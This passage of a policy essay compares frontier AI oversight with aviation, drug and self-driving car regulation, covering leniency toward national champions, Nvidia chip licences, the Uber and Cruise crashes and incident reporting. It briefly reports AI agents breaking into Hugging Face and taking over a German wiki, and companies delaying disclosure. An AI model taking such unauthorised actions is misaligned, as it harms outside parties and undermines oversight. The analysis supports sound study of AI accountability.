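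This check is weaker for AI. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there and restored it four weeks later with privacy notices and an age check. The European Commission can now order a company to withdraw a model. But a company can serve different versions in different countries at little cost, or stay out of a market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some models from Europe. A ban also protects people only if it keeps the product out. An airliner cannot land without permission, but OpenAI's agent got into Australia's Medicare portal from abroad, and anyone can download open weights.

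### Washington, Brussels and Beijing

American officials often cite China when they resist AI rules. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November 2026 Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, though he added that it needed watching. SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI.

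Attempts to override state AI laws also appeal to foreign competition. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and his order described a race with adversaries. Companies would dislike fifty sets of rules even without a foreign rival, so overriding state laws does not by itself prove favouritism. The Senate draft that Stan describes would override state laws but also let the federal government block a model, a power that a government intent only on protecting its companies would be unlikely to propose.

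Europe has fewer champions to protect. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct, while France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were lobbying against such rules. The AI Act kept binding rules for these models. The later delay to its duties for sensitive uses is weaker evidence of such leniency. Officials cited competitiveness, but the technical standards were also late, and the delay helps American suppliers as much as European ones.

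China's government softened its 2023 chatbot rules between the draft and the final text, and exempted services that companies do not offer to the public in China. A developer can therefore publish open weights to the world without the security assessment the rules require, which is what one would expect if the government ignored harm abroad. But China has also hurt its leading firms, for instance by halting the payments company Ant Group's share sale in 2020. Its leniency appears to depend on firms' political obedience as well as on foreign competition.

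### Nvidia and the chip licences

Nvidia's sales to China in 2026 are an export control issue rather than a product safety one, since the chips work as intended and the worry is who uses them. The case still tests whether a government will enforce its rules against a firm it favours.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200, an older but powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese buyers. A Commerce Department rule then replaced a presumption that applications would be refused with case-by-case review, and gave the government 25 per cent of the revenue. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests for 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips and approvals for more than 879,000.

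About 31 per cent of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon now lists as linked to China's military. However, Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that only Tencent, with 150,000 chips (17 per cent of those approved), was on the list when officials approved the sales. Few chips seem to have arrived at first. Nvidia booked $2.4 billion of H200 sales to China in the quarter to October but has since stopped shipping them.

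The handling of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, is harder to interpret. The Department of Justice (2026) says that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and inspected the company in June 2025, and that the Justice Department then took over the criminal case. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*, which relays a New York Times report, adds that Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the investigators in August 2025 and said the official in charge of export controls had authorised the contact. The investigators refused to meet the lawyer, and the official told them to follow normal procedure. Commerce later suspended its inquiry at the Justice Department's request.

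Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. Officials may have waited to protect the criminal case. Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers, and there is no public evidence that Nvidia's approach caused the delay.

The clearest evidence of favour is Trump's intervention on behalf of Huang, who resigned on 12 November over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Some American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later, after Trump and Vance pressed its directors. The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* reports that Huang testified on 3 December that he did not think Trump expected anything in return. He also said he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips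 into China, but that the company had not knowingly sold to them.

Enforcement continued, though. The Justice Department says 17 people have been charged with chip smuggling under Trump, and on 16 November Commerce restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote that rule.

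### Would restraint hand China the lead?

*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Whether safety rules would eliminate that lead depends on its size and on how much the rules slow research.

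Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. It estimates that open models lag by about four months. If American companies slowed by a given fraction while Chinese companies kept their pace, the lead would last for its current length divided by that fraction.

| American slowdown | A 4-month lead lasts | A 7-month lead lasts |
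|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 months | 70 months |
| 25% | 16 months | 28 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 14 months |
| Complete pause | 4 months | 7 months |

Competition with China is therefore a strong argument against a long pause by one country but a weak one against modest precautions. OpenAI's pause in September, which lasted less than two weeks, would have shortened a seven-month lead by at most about 7 per cent. Some safety work, such as testing a finished model while research continues, delays sales without slowing research much.

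The table may also be too pessimistic, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would probably slow somewhat if the leaders did. But if AI starts to automate AI research, a few months' lead could grow into a much larger advantage, and a small slowdown at the wrong moment would matter more. Benchmarks of released models are also weak evidence of what either country keeps secret.

Dario Amodei made a related reply in the essay that the Los Angeles Times describes, writing that slowing from an extremely fast rate to a somewhat fast one "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". He was discussing a speed limit that rival governments would agree on, and compared it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. He therefore assumes that each country can check the other, while the table covers an American slowdown without an agreement.

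The US government has not put its AI lead over China above all other concerns. It approved 879,000 AI chips for Chinese buyers, which it would be reluctant to do if it thought a few months' advantage was worth almost any safety risk. Supporters of the sales can argue that they keep China dependent on American technology, but that means accepting a small loss of lead for commercial reasons, and it is hard to see why the same loss would be unacceptable for the sake of safety.

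### The US–China dialogue in December 2026

In late September the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology. Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

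In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the United States and China had established the AI dialogue and were setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, reported that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

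Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Nothing published so far limits how fast either country develops AI or lets either inspect the other's work. The chip dispute adds further strain, and the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the 16 November rule.

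An incident channel between the two governments could still help, because a government that hears early about an escaped AI agent can protect its own networks. But it would do little to reduce each government's leniency toward its own companies unless the talks also gave each some confidence that the other was restraining its companies.

### How far leniency toward champions transfers

The motive for leniency is at least as strong in frontier AI as in aircraft or cars. Governments say openly that they want their companies to win, and American officials have cited that aim in opposing both international rules and state laws. Foreign regulators are a weaker check on AI companies than they were on Boeing, because models and their effects cross borders without permission.

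The evidence of actual leniency is thinner. In Nvidia's case, a president helped a favoured firm's chief executive, but the case does not concern an unsafe product. No public record shows a government excusing a known fault in an AI model to protect its maker, and in 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. The United States has few binding rules for frontier models, so any favour there is more likely to come from Congress not passing laws than from regulators overlooking violations.

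## Self-driving cars as a test within machine learning

Self-driving car companies train software on data, change it after release and compete in public, much as AI companies do. But their mistakes injure people on the street, where police and accident investigators can collect evidence. The industry is therefore a closer test than aircraft or drugs of how competition affects companies that build on machine learning. It also includes Waymo, which faced the same competition without a comparable disaster.

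### Uber in Tempe

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, and Uber set up its self-driving unit in 2015. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said that if a rival developed self-driving cars first and offered cheaper rides, "then Uber is no longer a thing" (Fortune, 2016). Anthony Levandowski, a former Waymo executive whose start-up Uber had bought, texted Kalanick that "second place is first loser", according to Levine and Somerville's Reuters report on a later court case.

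By March 2018, Uber's cars could drive about 13 miles before a person had to intervene, while Waymo's could drive nearly 5,600, according to New York Times figures reported by Cheddar. The gap may exaggerate how much better Waymo's cars drove, since the companies may have used different roads or told drivers to take over at different moments, but Uber was clearly far behind.

Seven current and former employees of Uber's self-driving unit told Business Insider in 2018 that its managers feared the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would close it, and wanted to impress him with a smooth demonstration ride in spring 2018. In November 2017, a planning document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a later public demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced that they were switching off the software's ability to brake or swerve sharply by itself.

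The engineers said their reason was safety, since a false alarm could make a car stop suddenly in traffic. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this some support. Uber's cars had 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode before the fatal one, and in 25 of them another driver hit the car from behind. A gentler ride would also have suited the managers, and the published evidence isn't enough to separate the two motives.

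On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at 45 mph in Tempe, Arizona, when Elaine Herzberg began pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It calculated that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if doing so could no longer prevent the crash. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

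Uber was relying on the operator in the driver's seat to step in. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent about a third of the drive looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Uber had also removed two safeguards. It switched off the Volvo's automatic braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the rest. In autumn 2017, Uber also cut the number of operators per car from two to one. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that some employees had raised safety concerns about this change. The change let Uber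 log twice as many miles with the same two drivers, according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*.

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit's testing operations, emailed executives and lawyers. Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, quotes his complaint that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February" and that several backup drivers did not seem properly vetted or trained. That rate is far higher than 37 incidents in 18 months, though Miller may have counted damage that happened while people were driving. Executives had little time to respond to the email, but the second operator had already been gone for five months.

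Uber stopped its road tests the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing a week later. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. It did not mention competition in its statement of cause. The evidence of competition with Waymo comes from Kalanick's words and from employees who spoke to journalists. It is good evidence of pressure but weaker evidence that the pressure led to any one decision.

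### Cruise in San Francisco

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire chief had objected that the cars were getting in her crews' way. One commissioner who voted in favour had been a lawyer at Cruise. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) got Cruise to halve its fleet in the city.

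Cruise was expanding into several other cities at the time. The New York Times later reported that insiders blamed a culture that put speed ahead of safety, and that chief executive Kyle Vogt wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated its rival Lyft.

On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. According to Cruise, the software misread this as a side impact, so the car pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

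Cruise (2024) is the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report on what officials were told, which Cruise filed with the utilities commission. By the morning after the collision, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman, including some of those who would brief officials. The briefers planned to play the full video and rely on it to show what had happened. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. Journalists got a video that ended before the Cruise car reached the woman. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting reports that their car had caused the first collision.

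The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October, 22 days after the accident, it suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars.

Quinn Emanuel found no intent to deceive regulators and blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" mentality, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). But the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

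Cruise's penalties were small, and losing its permit hurt it far more. It paid $112,500 to settle with the utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal car-safety regulator, NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars to update their software so they would stay still after this kind of collision. Vogt resigned, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding robotaxis, citing the cost of expansion and an increasingly competitive market.

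### Waymo's slower rollout

Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public only in 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. In 2019, the NTSB noted that Waymo was the only company with California's permit to test cars with nobody inside, and that it had not yet used the permit.

Waymo reported that, over about 127 million driverless miles to September 2025, its cars had about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and about 80 per cent fewer with any injury. Waymo's staff counted the crashes, which the company must also report to NHTSA, and estimated the human rate from police records for the same areas, with an allowance for unreported crashes. Outsiders can download the data, but Waymo chose the comparison. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead and found 92 per cent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles.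 This is useful support because injured people, rather than Waymo, file the claims.

Waymo's record provides much less evidence about deaths. American drivers are involved in about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would be expected to be involved in only one or two over the distance Waymo had covered.

Waymo also had a head start and Google's money, so its record does not prove that patience made its cars safer. The stopping rule for testing implies that a company in the lead loses less by waiting, so Waymo's caution may have been partly a result of its lead. Still, its success shows that a competitive industry need not reward the fastest firm. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and General Motors left the business in 2024.

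### Permits that differed by state

In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without the state's testing permit, arguing that it did not need one because a person sat behind the wheel. Some of the cars ran red lights. California revoked their registrations within days, and Uber moved them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them.

The NTSB compared the rules of three states in 2019. California required a permit for any test on public roads, along with operator training, testing in controlled conditions beforehand and crash reports. It had granted 62 permits for tests with an operator. Pennsylvania's permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing there had applied, and the state made each one supply more information before approving its application. Above 25 mph, Pennsylvania expected a second operator or extra training. Arizona required no application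 if someone was in the car, and had not changed this rule since Herzberg's death. The NTSB cautioned that no comprehensive study had measured which rules worked. California's reports on how often software handed over to a driver may have backfired, because a company could improve its figures by letting the software keep driving in situations it handled badly.

More recently, Tesla went further toward driverless service in Texas than in California, which had stricter rules. It began selling robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 it started offering some rides without one. California had given Tesla a permit only for tests with a driver, so its service around San Francisco still had people at the wheel.

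By mid-January 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes of its Austin robotaxis to NHTSA, over perhaps 800,000 miles. That is a high rate, but many were minor bumps that human drivers seldom report. Tesla, unlike Waymo, had also withheld its crash descriptions as confidential business information, so outsiders could not tell who was at fault. In July 2025 Elon Musk had predicted that the robotaxi service could reach half of the American population by the end of the year. It reached only two metropolitan areas, so the pressure to be first did not override every constraint.

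### Which mechanisms appeared

| Mechanism | Uber | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure on timing | Yes: fewer operators per car, and a demonstration to prepare | Probably: rapid expansion, though no document links it to the fault |
| Design too costly to change | No: Uber fixed the radar conflict after the crash | No: an update corrected the fault |
| Ignored warnings | Yes: Miller's email and objections to the single operator | Partly: leaders knew within hours but did not make sure that regulators did |
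| Slow detection | Only for the operators' phone use | No |
| Patching in place of testing | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |
| Weak permits | Yes: Arizona had no application process | Partly: California had permits but allowed the expansion |

There was little sign of lock-in. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had moved its radar to another frequency and left Volvo's braking system on. Money already spent also did not keep either parent company in the business.

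Cameras inside Uber's self-driving cars recorded the operators, and the company caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. But detection was slow because supervisors usually watched the video only after somebody had reported a problem. AI companies made the same mistake in 2026, when they left records of their agents' break-ins unsearched for weeks or months.

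Patching is the hardest mechanism to judge. Cruise estimated that without the update a similar collision would happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. Several more months on the road would probably not have exposed the fault, although a simulation of a person trapped under the car might have. This supports the argument for learning from use, but Cruise learned the lesson from an accident that badly injured a pedestrian. A patch can also fail. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars were passing stopped school buses in Austin, and the school district said this had continued after an earlier update.

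### Why regulators stopped Cruise within weeks

The harm was obvious because firefighters had to free a woman from under a car that everyone in the city knew was Cruise's. Several agencies were dealing with Cruise at once, so the DMV could learn from another agency what Cruise had failed to tell it. The DMV could then suspend Cruise's permit immediately, without first winning a court case, and Cruise had to satisfy the DMV to get it back. Suspension also caused the public little inconvenience, because passengers could take a taxi.

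| Condition | Cruise | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is visible | Yes | Yes for some break-ins, no for dependence or lost skills |
| Harm points to one maker | Yes, from the car itself | Often only the maker's records can show it |
| Harm is local | Yes, one city | No, one model serves many countries |
| An agency can stop the product | Yes, by suspending a permit | In the EU since August 2026, but not under American federal law |
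| Stopping it is cheap for the public | Yes, a few hundred cars | No, hundreds of millions of people use the largest services |

After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, no regulator would have known which company to stop until OpenAI admitted the agents were its own.

The DMV could halt Cruise's driverless cars without banning self-driving cars in general, and a permit for AI might work the same way. An authority could suspend a model's ability to run code or use websites but leave the chatbot available, which would be much less disruptive than withdrawing the whole model. But companies can move an AI service out of an authority's reach more easily than Uber moved its cars to Arizona, and users can download open weights from anywhere.

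### How far the self-driving record transfers

Time pressure and the withholding of bad news should transfer readily to frontier AI, because both appeared in companies that use the same methods as AI developers and have much the same engineering culture. Luu, an engineer who condensed the Quinn Emanuel report, thinks the conduct it condemns is normal in the technology industry, and probably more open than at most large technology companies. That is one person's judgment, but the reporting delays at OpenAI and Google in 2026 are consistent with it.

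Quick correction transfers much less well to frontier AI. Cruise's case is good evidence that an agency can stop a company during a race by withdrawing its permit, but the DMV acted only after someone had been hurt. If a model could cause a catastrophe the first time it failed, an agency with the same power would act too late unless it responded to near misses.

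## Incident reporting, investigation and monitoring after sale

An authority can respond to a near miss only if it hears about it. Those who see a near miss first are often pilots or engineers who would have to admit a mistake to report it, or companies that would prefer customers not to know. Aviation and medicine have found ways to get this information anyway, and in September 2026 Sam Altman said that AI companies should copy aviation.

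### Confidential reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. After a controller cleared them to approach, the crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

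The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had little reason to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over in 1976. Under its Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a signed report. Staff may phone the person for details. They then remove anything that identifies the person and return the part of the form that carries the name. They put the rest in a public database and alert the FAA or the industry to urgent hazards. In exchange, the FAA does not penalise someone who unintentionally broke a rule and reported it within ten days, unless the case involves an accident or a crime, or the person has another violation in the past five years.

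The system has collected more than two million reports. Nobody can say how many accidents it has prevented, because people choose what to report. If reports of a hazard double, the hazard may have become more common, or pilots may have heard about it and started reporting it.

### Why airlines shared data with rivals

In 1997 airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Higgins writes in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that the group decided early that airlines would not compete on safety and would share their data openly. Analysts now check recordings from ordinary flights for signs of trouble, such as runway approaches that are getting faster or less well aligned.

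The FAA says that the risk of dying on an American airliner fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, and credits the team along with new aircraft, regulations and other work. The team's share of the improvement is hard to determine. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, estimates that the risk worldwide has roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s, which would account for a fall of 50 per cent. The team also formed just after an unusually bad year, 1996, when two American crashes killed 340 people, so some improvement was likely by luck alone. Regulators also made one of the most useful changes, a cockpit warning of rising ground ahead, compulsory. Sharing data probably helped airlines decide what to fix, but nobody has measured its effect separately from the rules and the better aircraft.

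It isn't obvious why rivals would help each other at all. Suppose that an airline knows how to prevent a fault that a competitor also has, and that sharing the lesson lowers the competitor's chance of a crash by $p$. If the competitor crashes, the first airline loses $s$ because frightened passengers stop flying, but gains $g$ from passengers who switch to it. Sharing also exposes it to a cost $e$, from lawsuits, penalties or lost secrets. It pays to share when

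$$p\,(s-g) > e.$$

People in aviation usually say that $s$ is large, because one airline's crash scares every airline's customers. A 1998 study of share prices after crashes, by Jean-Claude Bosch, Woodrow Eckard and Vijay Singal, found that airlines that flew many of the same routes as the one that crashed tended to gain, while the others tended to lose. Fear of flying therefore explains only part of the cooperation. The rest depended on keeping $e$ low. Analysts removed the airlines' names, the FAA agreed not to punish most violations that the data revealed, and a non-profit organisation, MITRE, ran the shared database for the FAA, so no airline had to hand its records to a competitor.

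### An investigator with no power to fine

The NTSB has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975. It can demand records and take charge of wreckage, but it cannot fine anyone or order a repair. Airlines and manufacturers lend its investigations engineers who know the aircraft, but may not send lawyers or insurers. Courts cannot admit the board's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though lawyers can use the facts it gathers.

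Companies therefore have less to fear from talking to the NTSB than to a prosecutor. The board also does not certify aircraft, so it can criticise the FAA without having to defend its own decisions.

Its weakness is that the FAA can ignore it. In January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The helicopter route left at most 75 feet between helicopters and aircraft landing on one of the runways, according to AP's *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026). The FAA had not moved the route after a similar near miss in 2013, and in 2023 it refused a regional supervisor's request to reduce traffic. The FAA also had data, which it did not act on, in which the NTSB counted 85 occasions in a little over three years when a helicopter and an airliner came dangerously close at that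 airport.

The NTSB had recommended since 2008 that aircraft carry equipment that receives other aircraft's positions (WTOP News, *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths*, 2026). Its chair said this would have warned the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision (Shepardson, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, 2026). The FAA had still not agreed to require the equipment in September 2026, and the NTSB rated 11 of the 33 FAA responses to its recommendations after the crash unacceptable. The House and Senate had each passed or nearly passed a remedy, but they had not agreed on one by late July (Shepardson, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*, 2026). Aviation's reporting and investigation can therefore identify a hazard years in advance, but people can still die from it if the regulator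 doesn't act.

### Watching drugs after Vioxx

Medicine had two separate problems. Companies could leave unfavourable results out of their papers, and nobody systematically tracked what happened to patients once a drug was on sale.

Trial registration helps readers notice when a trial goes unreported or its researchers change the outcome they measure. Researchers record the trial and its intended outcome in a public database before enrolling patients. Leading medical journals announced in September 2004, two weeks before Merck withdrew Vioxx, that they would stop publishing unregistered trials. In 2007 Congress made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post the results, usually within a year.

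Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large heart-disease trials funded by the American government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit from the treatment. Of the 25 published later, after researchers had begun registering their main outcomes in advance, only two did. Registration may have stopped researchers from searching the data for any outcome that showed a benefit. Ordinary care had also improved by then, so it was harder for a new treatment to do better.

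The duty to post trial results has worked less well, because the government hardly enforced it. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that were due to report and found in 2020 that 41 per cent had reported on time and 64 per cent had reported at all.

The FDA addresses the second problem with Sentinel, a system Congress ordered in the same 2007 law. Insurers and health systems keep their own records in a common format. The FDA sends them a program that counts, for example, heart attacks among people who take a drug and people who take an alternative, and they return the totals without patients' names. Unlike reports from doctors, these totals include the number of users as well as the number of injuries.

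Jeffrey Brown and colleagues tested regular safety checks on old records from American health plans. The checks would have flagged heart attacks among Vioxx users after 34 months, whereas Merck withdrew the drug more than five years after launch. But the researchers already knew which drug and which harm to look for.

Sentinel's early record is mixed. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. A quick Sentinel analysis found that bleeding was no more common than with warfarin, the older drug, which suggested that doctors were reporting it more often because dabigatran was new. A more careful study of Medicare patients later found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but more in the gut. In their 2015 review, *A Vision Not Realized*, Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg judged that Sentinel had contributed little to the FDA's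 decisions.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

Altman told a conference on 15 September 2026 that "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology" and named the FAA and the NTSB as models, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). The next day OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six incidents in which its models behaved in ways it did not intend. Any employee can flag a case. Safety staff then decide whether to publish it, within six business days if it is ready and 12 if it needs a minor investigation, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

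The framework would be a large improvement if OpenAI kept to it. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the discovery dates of the problems OpenAI reported. The company reported the most recent one 38 days after discovering it, and several others after 114 days. But the framework sets no deadline for cases that need a large investigation, and The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack would have been one of these.

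OpenAI still decides for itself which incidents to report. According to a Reuters report carried in NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. The company has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot also reported similar incidents months after they happened.

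So far this resembles an airline publishing its own safety bulletins. In NASA's system, by contrast, the people who read the reports have no stake in the airline's reputation, and the people who file them get something in return.

### Reporting duties in law

| Where | Deadline | Who reads the report |
|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; in the urgent cases, an authority such as the police |
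| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| European Union | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The EU's deadlines for reporting incidents come from a code of practice that OpenAI and most of its main rivals have signed. Developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The AI Act itself only requires them to report without undue delay.

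These laws define incidents narrowly. According to The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), California's law covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, harm on a catastrophic scale, and a model that deceives its developer to get round safety controls. Developers who fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million. The law did not cover the Hugging Face attack, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), presumably because nobody was hurt. The German wiki incident does not fit cleanly into either of the EU's categories, security breaches and serious harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

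OpenAI has since asked California to extend its law. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would have developers monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass an outsider's security and compromise confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face incident but might still leave out the wiki, which probably held nothing confidential. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the details could matter well beyond California because other governments are watching how the state applies its law.

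The larger weakness is that an AI company's report could stay inside the government office that receives it, as United's 1974 warning stayed inside the airline. California's reports go to an office that mainly prepares for earthquakes and wildfires. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that the reports might not be accessible to the public and that their consequences are unclear. From January 2027 the office must send the state legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed (State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), but a yearly summary is of little use to another developer whose models may have the same fault now.

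### Who would investigate an AI accident

METR and Redwood Research published an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August, six weeks after it began, faster than the NTSB finishes most reports. But they had no legal right to OpenAI's records. If OpenAI had refused to share them, the public would have had only the company's account and what Hugging Face could reconstruct from its servers. An investigator with the NTSB's power to demand records could also have looked for the attacker on the first day, by asking the few companies that could plausibly have been the source to search their logs.

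Several people have proposed something like this for AI. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has for years argued for a national algorithms safety board. Murdick and Vogel (2025), in *AI needs the equivalent of the ‘black box’ in aviation*, call for AI systems that record what happened before a failure, compulsory reporting of high-risk incidents, and confidential, voluntary reporting of other incidents. Higgins suggests an AI counterpart to the airline safety team, and a button in every AI product that would send users' complaints to both that body and the company.

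The closest precedent, the Cyber Safety Review Board, is discouraging. The Biden administration set it up in 2022 on the NTSB's model to examine major computer break-ins. It could not compel anyone to testify, and its members included people from technology companies. It still concluded bluntly in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email service. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating a Chinese attack on American telephone companies. Because the board was created by executive order, a new president could end it. The NTSB rests on a statute, which is much harder to undo, although Trump removed its vice chair a few months later.

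### What AI reporting still lacks

A common definition of an incident would have to cover near misses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that sorts press stories into incidents, where an AI system did harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. In the OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), a company's warning about its future models counts as a hazard, although no system had done anything. Because the monitor relies on press stories, its counts partly measure publicity. The German wiki case, which OpenAI kept quiet, could not have appeared there until a reporter found out.

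As with drugs, a count of incidents also needs a count of uses. The number of incidents that a company reports is roughly

$$R = N \times f \times d,$$

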